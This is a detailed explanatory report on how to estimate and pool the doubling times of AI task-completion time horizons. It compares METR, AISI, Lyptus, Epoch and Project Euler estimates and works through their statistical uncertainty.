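# Forecasting AI progress from a small number of capability-trend estimates

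## What a capability trend is and what it means to pool several estimates

A capability trend is the rate at which some measured ability of AI systems grows. To extrapolate a trend, forecasters measure how fast the ability has grown, assume how long that pace will last, and calculate when the ability will reach a level that matters to them, such as completing a software project that would take a programmer a month.

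The few published estimates of the rate disagree, and many of them share the same AI models and test tasks. Pooling means computing one figure, the pooled estimate, from several of them. Medical researchers have long combined conflicting studies this way, which they call meta-analysis, and economists and meteorologists have a separate literature on combining forecasts. Both approaches apply to AI progress, although a forecaster usually has only two to five estimates to work with.

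### Benchmarks, frontier models and the time horizon

Most measurements of AI capability start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A rise in score from 40% to 60% may be a large step or a small one, depending on the tasks, so METR, a research non-profit, proposed a unit that a layperson can picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then computed each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability (50% unless said otherwise).

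One of their tasks, munge_data, is to infer from examples the rules for converting data files from one format to another, then write a Python script that applies them. It takes a skilled human 56 minutes. METR (2026) lists an original and a revised horizon estimate for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original was also 56 minutes, which means METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task as long as munge_data.

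The calculation fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a survey of nine existing benchmarks, gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's tasks. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

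A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since many people could split them up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new measurements, also shows that the 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

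Researchers find a trend by plotting horizons against release dates, usually only for frontier models, meaning those that set a new record on the measure when released. If they included every model, a run of small, cheap ones could flatten the line while the best systems kept improving.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time D is the calendar time in which the time horizon doubles. With D in months, a horizon of h₀ today becomes h₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 8 if the doubling time is 8 months and by a factor of 64 if it is 4 months.

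Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, a ratio of 3,300 or nearly twelve doublings. On an ordinary chart almost every model before the last few would lie flat along the bottom. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D

The slope of the line is the number of doublings per month, and its reciprocal is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the calculation of horizons doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the calculation.

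On a logarithmic scale, if METR's human times were all ten times too long, the whole line would shift but its slope would stay the same. The slope would change if the times were wrong by a factor that varied with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in METR's data barely get harder for AI models as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The technical advance needed for each doubling of human time varies with task length.

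Doubling times are best pooled as logarithms, because the result is then the same whether one starts from the doubling times or from the corresponding rates. For example, the plain average of 4 months and 8 months is 6 months, but averaging the corresponding rates, 3 and 1.5 doublings a year, gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Averaging on the logarithmic scale gives 5.7 months in both cases.

### What a study estimates, and how far off it can be

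An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, specified down to the tasks, success rate, models and period. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the estimand for a single model's horizon. They group a whole population of tasks by how long each takes a human, and the horizon is the length at which the model's average success rate is 50%. A different population of tasks gives a different quantity, even though both are called the model's horizon.

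When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed part of the difference to a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The choice of reference human can also make a large difference. METR timed contractors with about five years' experience on average, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, used a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

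Even with the estimand settled, a study tests only some of the tasks and some of the models, so its estimate would be off by chance even if its method were right. This is sampling error. The standard error gives its typical size, measured as the standard deviation of the estimates that many repeats with fresh samples would produce. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and a sound method produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeats. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They obtained the interval by recomputing the trend 10,000 times on tasks and runs redrawn at random from their own data. It corresponds to a standard error of about 9% on the logarithmic scale.

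Heterogeneity, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true trends across studies. It is the spread that would remain in their estimates if every study had unlimited tasks and models.

### Why two studies can disagree

Suppose one study finds a doubling time of 4 months in programming and another finds 8 months in operating desktop software. If each has a standard error of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, their intervals run from about 2 to 8 months and from 4 to 16. Two studies of the same trend would differ by this much or more about one time in six. Chance is enough to explain the difference, so the two results can be pooled by averaging them, which gives a better estimate of the shared trend than either figure alone.

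With standard errors of 0.10, the intervals shrink to 3.3–4.9 and 6.6–9.7 months, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in a million times. One remaining explanation is that the domains progress at different speeds. In that case τ would be near 0.5, meaning that a typical domain's doubling time is a factor of 1.6 above or below the centre, though two domains are very little evidence for that number. The pooled estimate of 5.7 months would then not match the doubling time of either programming or desktop software.

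The other explanation is bias, an error that pushes a study's result in a consistent direction. Testing more tasks and models reduces sampling error but not bias. An equally weighted average of a sound study and a biased one still has half the bias, measured on the logarithmic scale.

A real pair of estimates has almost exactly this ratio. Kwa and colleagues computed a doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models on their own tasks, and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. They suggested that the difference could come from how task times were measured. The SWE-bench times are for programmers who already know the code, so they may understate how long outside contractors would need, especially for the easier tasks. Weaker models, which solve mainly easy tasks, would then be assigned horizons that are too short, and progress since then would look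 too fast. The two doubling times alone are not enough to tell whether this happened, and checking would require timing contractors on the easy SWE-bench tasks.

### Three questions a forecaster may have

A forecaster may want to estimate the average trend across domains, the trend in one domain, or the trend in the coming year. These estimates differ a good deal in precision, and published forecasts do not always make clear which one they give.

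Five studies in five domains might each have a standard error of 0.10, with a pooled doubling time of 6 months and a spread between domains, τ, known to be 0.5. The 95% interval for the average trend would then run from about 3.8 to 9.4 months. If one of the studies measured a doubling time of 6 months in its domain, that study alone would give an interval of 4.9 to 7.3 months for that domain. For a domain that nobody has measured, the forecaster must add the spread between domains to the uncertainty about their average, which widens the interval to between 2 and 18 months. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because the forecaster must also estimate τ from the same five numbers.

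The rate of progress may change in the coming year, and comparing domains cannot settle whether it will. On its enlarged suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The shorter doubling time may reflect a lasting acceleration or just a few strong releases, but in either case a forecaster needs to allow for changes of pace. The size of that allowance should be based on how much the rate has changed in the past, and more studies of the same years add little evidence about that. Only a few models set records in a single year, so the growth measured over that year will also vary randomly around the underlying rate.

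### Why estimates are few

Timing people on tasks is expensive. The original METR suite needed more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of skilled work, and one of the paper's main authors later wrote in a METR note that building and timing the tasks was "super expensive". More capable models have to be tested on longer tasks, which take more hours to time. Four attempts at one 40-hour task take 160 hours, so thirty such tasks would need nearly twice the hours of the whole original effort. For long tasks, METR has mostly used estimated times instead. Its enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had human timings for only five of them.

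Frontier models are scarce too. The 2025 paper covered 12 of them over six years, and the trend on the enlarged suite uses 11. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some notable releases because it lacks the capacity to evaluate them. Developers also withdraw old models, which is one reason METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks.

Most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months of their introduction, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Once models solve nearly everything in a suite, it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports the resulting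 uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America (2026) in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

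Some domains yield no usable estimate. The method requires that longer tasks be harder for AI models, but METR found that the length of a video hardly affected models' success in video understanding.

### From single estimates to a dated forecast

The work proceeds in this order:

1. Fix the question: the domain, the success rate, the horizon that counts as the target, and whether the forecast concerns an average, one domain or the coming year.
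2. Collect the estimates, and record for each its estimand, its standard error, and the models and tasks it shares with the others.
3. Convert them all to the logarithm of a doubling time. Some need an extra step, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, computed from results on many benchmarks.
4. Consider which trends researchers were likely to measure and publish, and correct for the selection where the data allow it.
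5. Pool the estimates, with weights that reflect sampling error, heterogeneity and overlap.
6. Widen the result to suit the question, for an unmeasured domain or for a change of pace.
7. Count the doublings between today's horizon and the target, and multiply by the doubling time.

The last step is simple arithmetic, but its inputs are uncertain. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, a working month, takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months at a 4-month doubling time and 30 months at an 8-month one. The starting point matters about as much. At the 4-month pace, reaching 167 hours would take 20 months if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours and about 5 months if it was 66 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends lines fitted to METR's data to estimate when horizons would reach 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Its uncertainty bands come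 from resampling the models 10,000 times and leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, so they are probably too narrow.

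## The published estimates and what each one measures

Published doubling times for AI time horizons range from just over two months to about twenty months. Most estimates use METR's method, which METR applied to software tasks and other researchers later applied to cybersecurity and mathematics. The studies use different kinds of tasks, start dates and success rates, and they measure task length by the working time of different groups of people. These differences probably explain much of the spread.

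### Software engineering

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, called SWAA, to cover single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds. GPT-2's horizon is 2 seconds, so the trend could not reach back to 2019 without such short tasks.

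METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Because the measure leaves out failed attempts, a task that half the people fail gets the same length as one that everyone completes, if the successful times are the same. METR corrected for this in its later survey of other benchmarks where it had the data. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the human time themselves. Each model made about eight attempts at every task.

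Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months) at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval of 5.5 to 7.9 months. At an 80% success rate the doubling time was 204 days, which suggests that a study using 80% can be compared with one using 50%. That may not hold for newer models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Because these changes affect only the newest models, they would alter the slope of the trend, making growth look slower at 50% and faster at 80%.

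Kwa and colleagues also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel and whether its environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. This gives some support for applying METR's growth rate to real projects, even if the horizons there are shorter.

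On its enlarged suite, METR found a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 (95% interval 3.5 to 5.3) and 2.9 months since 2024. It also published a doubling time of 6.5 months for the whole period since 2019, so the choice of start date alone changes the result by a factor of more than two. METR gave no interval for the 2.9-month and 6.5-month figures. The 6.5-month figure is not an independent confirmation of the original result, because METR carried over the horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the old suite.

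Kwa and colleagues estimate that the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 2.3 months from late 2023 through 2024. Two papers from 2026 refit METR's data, so they add no new measurements. Nguyen and Fithian reproduce METR's chart to criticise the method behind it. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, both excluding models with horizons above 16 hours.

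### Other domains, from existing scores

For its 2025 survey of nine benchmarks, METR calculated horizons from scores that others had published and its own estimates of how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new experiments. Many leaderboards give only one percentage per model, which is too little to find both the horizon h and the steepness β of the success curve. In those cases METR set β to 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

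The resulting doubling time depends heavily on the assumed β. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes ten minutes and the best score rises from 30% to 70% in a year. With β at 0.6, the horizon grows from 3.8 to 27 minutes, which is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the true β were 1.2, the same scores would mean a doubling time of 8.5 months. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark where the true β is much higher than 0.6, METR found that the approximate method gave faster growth than the full calculation.

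The human times vary in quality too. For OSWorld, a test of operating desktop software, METR divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72 to allow for human failures. For a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, Thomas Kwa estimated how test-takers should divide the 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For MATH, another set of contest problems, he timed himself.

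METR found that time horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months on software and reasoning benchmarks, which include its own software tasks, contest mathematics and science questions. On the mock AIME, the doubling time was about 3 months. Horizons for operating software and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but grew at similar rates. The 2-to-6-month range reflects differences between benchmarks and does not measure the uncertainty in any one estimate. METR described the individual results as "fairly noisy" and gave no intervals with these headline rates.

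The estimate for Tesla's self-driving system is the slow one, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a different method for it, starting from the average time the system drives between failures. That measures how reliably the system drives, while the time horizon on software tasks measures how big a project a model can finish. The estimate also covers only one company's product. It shows that some AI capabilities improve far more slowly than programming, but it isn't a second measurement of the software trend.

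### Offensive cybersecurity

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking tasks. He used 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest require a single terminal command, and the longest come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. For the 40 most competitive capture-the-flag tasks, he mostly used the time the first successful team needed. He estimated nearly all the other times, mostly with help from an AI model.

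The trend covers seven models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each given one attempt per task. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes. Peters reported an R² of 0.94, which measures how closely the points follow the line, but no confidence interval. If that R² refers to a straight line through the logarithms of the seven horizons, the standard error of the slope is about 11%, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is roughly 3.9 to 7.0 months, not counting any error in the task times.

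The early models are a bigger problem. A trend that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in June 2025 gives a horizon of about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, the date Peters assigns to GPT-2, but his shortest tasks take half a second. He also gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all competition tasks without running them, which is reasonable but means their horizons depend only on the short tasks. The trend has no models between March 2022 and June 2024, so these early points strongly influence the slope.

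Later in 2025, Peters and Jack Payne announced an extension meant to remove the main weaknesses. They planned to add tasks built on real software vulnerabilities, run each model three to five times per task, and pay a security expert for time estimates. Peters later wrote in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his grants had led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit, and to a study with ten professional security practitioners.

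The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the Lyptus result. On 291 tasks and at a 50% success rate, the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The article gives no uncertainty intervals. It gives a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is 8.5 doublings in about seven years, or one every ten months, which agrees with the 9.8-month figure.

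Peters's note and the Lyptus study both cover hacking tasks at 50% success since 2019, but their doubling times differ by a factor of two. Their starting points can explain the difference, since Lyptus gives GPT-2 a horizon of thirty seconds, about a thousand times what Peters's line implies. Lyptus involved professionals in its human times, which favours its figure, but a 2019 model that can do hardly any of the tasks is hard to place in either study. Lyptus's rate since 2024 is safer than its rate since 2019 because it doesn't depend on GPT-2.

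Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, so the token limit is part of what the estimate measures, along with the success rate. The Lyptus researchers took the gain as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress. A fixed limit leads to an underestimate if newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones do.

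The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of hacking tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on horizons at an 80% success rate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In that setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI kept the limit low because without it the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizons.

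In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. AISI called the change an acceleration but noted that its earlier estimates rest on even fewer models, so some of the change may be due to chance. A forecaster should use the February figure in place of the November one, because both come from the same series of measurements.

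AISI tested how much the 4.7-month estimate depends on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range is narrower than a 95% interval because each recalculation still uses all the other models. For a range this wide, the jackknife, a standard way to turn such results into a standard error, gives at least 0.6 months. The 95% interval would then be at least as wide as 3.5 to 5.9 months. That doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, only six of which take eight hours or more.

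AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% success, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. METR's own doubling time since 2024 is 2.9 months at 50% success. The difference may come from the success rate, AISI's later start date or the choice of models.

### Mathematical programming problems

Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems that usually require writing a program to solve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fits METR's success curve to 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 recent problems. The site records how long after publication each user first submits a correct answer. Some users start late, so Holmes and Schmitt used only the five fastest times for each problem. Their human times therefore come from the quickest solvers in a public contest,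 whereas METR's come from skilled contractors.

A line fitted to seven record-setting models from March 2025 to March 2026 gives a doubling time of about 75 days, or 2.5 months. Over those 345 days the best horizon rose 47-fold, from about five minutes to 4.3 hours. A line through only the first and last models would give 62 days, so the estimate depends noticeably on how one fits the seven points. Holmes and Schmitt present the 75-day figure as a description of their data and give no interval for it.

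The models also faced different problems. The evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 ended at problem 970, while GPT-5.4's went on to problem 992. If the two sets of problems differ in how hard they are for AI at the same human time, that difference would appear in the trend as faster or slower progress. There is also little data near the top of the range, since only three or four of the 50 problems take humans longer than the best models' horizons. The 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

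### An index over many benchmarks

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times to produce a trend. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The fit assumes that a single number describes a model, but Claude models, for instance, do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

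The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To convert units into horizons, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's 2025 horizons for the same models and found this relation, with the horizon h in minutes:

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. The horizon doubles each time the score rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units. At 0.55 units a year, the doubling time is 4.1 months, and the ends of the interval give 3.4 and 5.0 months. Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text and about 4 in a footnote, which is closer to the formula's result.

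The interval of 3.4 to 5.0 months does not include the uncertainty in the conversion. The relation used for the conversion accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and because it comes from METR's data, any errors in those data also affect the conversion. The figure of 3.69 applies only to the paper's own units. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, so a forecaster using the published points must first convert them.

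Ho and colleagues found a bend in the trend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In terms of horizons, this shortens the doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3. The 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for declaring an acceleration. Their procedure also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data with steady growth. The bend is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself, though METR's and Lyptus's rates since 2024 are also faster than their rates since 2019.

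### The estimates side by side

The table gives all doubling times in months. "Contractors" means that METR timed skilled professionals on most tasks, although it estimated the times for most of the long tasks in the 2026 suite.

| Study | Tasks | Human times | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software and research | Contractors | 50% | 2019–2025 | 6.8 | 5.5–7.9 |
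| Kwa and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for engineers who know the code | 50% | Late 2023–2024 | 2.3 | None |
| METR, 2026 suite | Software and research | Contractors | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 | None |
| METR, 2026 suite | Software and research | Contractors | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 |
| METR, 2026 suite | Software and research | Contractors | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 | None |
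| AISI, from METR's data | Software and research | Contractors | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 | None |
| METR, survey | Software and reasoning benchmarks | Mixed, many estimated | 50% | Varies, to 2025 | 2–6 | None |
| METR, survey | Tesla self-driving | None; time between failures | Not applicable | To 2025 | About 20 | None |
| Peters | Hacking | Mostly estimates | 50% | 2019–2025 | About 5 | None; 3.9–7.0 implied by R² |
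| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | Ten professionals took part | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 | None in the article |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Hacking | Ten professionals took part | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 | None in the article |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Over a third timed | 50% and 80% | To November 2025 | 8 | None |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Over a third timed | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 | None; 4.1–5.0 with one model left out |
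| Holmes and Schmitt | Project Euler | Five fastest solvers | 50% | March 2025–March 2026 | 2.5 | None |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Conversion through METR's horizons | 50% | Full series | 4.1 | 3.4–5.0, conversion taken as exact |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | Conversion through METR's horizons | 50% | Since April 2024 | 3.3 | None |

Few of these estimates measure the same quantity. Kwa and colleagues' 6.8 months and METR's 6.5 are both doubling times for the 50% horizon on software tasks since 2019, but they use different task suites. Peters's five months and Lyptus's 9.8 use nearly the same definition for hacking tasks. Lyptus's 5.7 months and AISI's 4.7 have similar token limits and recent start dates, but Lyptus's estimate uses 50% success and AISI's uses 80%.

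### What a software forecast can use

One figure in the table, METR's 2.9 months, directly measures the doubling time of the 50% time horizon on software tasks since 2024. METR's old suite gives 109 days (3.6 months) for the same period, but the revision replaces that figure. A forecaster who counted both would be counting largely the same models and tasks twice. The same applies to the 143 days (4.7 months) that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 from 2024 models.

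Two more estimates are candidates if the question is defined more loosely. AISI's estimate of 4.2 months reuses METR's results at a different success rate, so it shows how much the analyst's choices matter but adds no new tasks. SWE-bench Verified adds new tasks, but its trend ends in 2024 and its task times may exaggerate the growth. LiveCodeBench might have been a third candidate, but METR's text gives only the 2-to-6-month range for the whole group of benchmarks. Software capability since 2024 therefore has one estimate that closely matches the question and one rough second measurement.

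The forecaster can also use the recent hacking figures from Lyptus and AISI, assuming that skill at hacking grows about as fast as skill at programming. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it. That would give four estimates, each from a different set of tasks, of 2.3, 2.9, 4.7 and 5.7 months. The accounts from METR, AISI and The Decoder don't give a 95% interval for any of the four. METR's interval for the period since 2023 can't be used instead, because it runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months and so excludes the 2.9-month estimate for the period since 2024.

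## How uncertain a single trend estimate is

A forecaster who pools doubling times needs a standard error for each one, but most published figures don't even include an interval. METR's software trend is the best documented, so its sources of error are the easiest to see. METR's intervals cover the choice of tasks and chance variation between individual attempts, but they leave out other errors, some of which are about as large.

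### From task results to a horizon

METR's calculation has two stages. The first fits the success curve described earlier, which becomes a straight line when the chance of success p is written as odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The fit finds the horizon h and steepness β that make the model's results on tasks of length t most likely. Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families wouldn't dominate the fit.

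The horizon depends on results at every task length, including lengths far from h. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range containing the best models' horizons for most of 2025.

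Eight attempts at one task carry much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. METR usually runs a model six to eight times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

For most models, METR's 95% interval for the time horizon runs from about half the estimate to about double it. Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

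### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage fits a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. If xᵢ is the release date of model i in months and yᵢ is log₂ of its horizon, the slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where the bars mark averages. The doubling time is 1/b. If the models scatter independently around the line, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², with s² = Σeᵢ² / (n − 2)

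where eᵢ is a model's vertical distance from the line and n is the number of models.

METR's January 2026 comparison of its two suites lists horizons on the enlarged suite for six models that set records when released.

| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
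| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

A line through these six rises by 0.222 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR's figure from all 11 frontier models is 4.3 months. The typical distance from the line, s, is 0.66 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, and the standard error of the slope is about 10%. With so few points, a 95% interval for the slope extends 2.8 standard errors either side instead of about two, which gives a range of 3.5 to 6.3 months for the doubling time.

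With 11 evenly spaced models, the same scatter and the same 32 months, the estimate would have a standard error of about 8% and an interval of 3.6 to 5.3 months. Lengthening the period reduces the error more than adding models does. Spreading 11 models over twice the time halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same period reduces it by only about 30%.

Adding models averages out only the errors that differ from model to model. Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor remain, but they don't change the slope. Much of the error from the choice of tasks is of this kind. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, so an easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

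An error that grows as models improve matters more, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose the horizon for the first GPT-4 is right, the one for Opus 4.5 is twice its true length, and the overstatement grows steadily in between. The true doubling time would then be 5.2 months instead of 4.5. The points would lie just as close to the line as they would without the overstatement, so the standard error would not reflect it.

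### The choice of tasks

METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. The January comparison shows what happened when METR changed the tasks. It gives these doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them:

| Models released | Old suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
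| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The perfect agreement over the full period is less reassuring than it looks. On the new tasks, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The GPT-4 versions are the first points in a fit that begins in 2023, so lowering them makes the line steeper. They have little influence on the slope of a fit that begins in 2019 because they are nearer the middle, and the horizons of the three models before them did not change.

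METR notes that the new suite's estimate of 131 days falls within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211. But that interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks come from the old one. The two suites' intervals imply standard errors of about 12.5% and 10.4%. If METR had only added more tasks of the same kind, the doubling time would typically have moved by about 7% (the square root of the difference between the squared standard errors), but it moved by 23% on the logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough, because METR also revised 53 tasks and fitted slightly different models to the two suites. Still, it supports METR's explanation that the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty. Two versions of one suite, built by the same organisation for the same purpose, can apparently have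 true trends that differ by something like 20%.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests, from its in-house Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from AISI. It ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. The changes don't consistently favour newer or older models, so they probably add noise to the trend more than they change its slope. METR attributes only a small share of the difference between suites to the software.

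### Estimated human times

METR has human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the newest models' horizons depend heavily on estimated times. Older models' horizons depend on shorter tasks, most of which people did complete. Errors in the estimated times could therefore change the slope of the trend. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low. Kwa is less worried about the long-run trend, since the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

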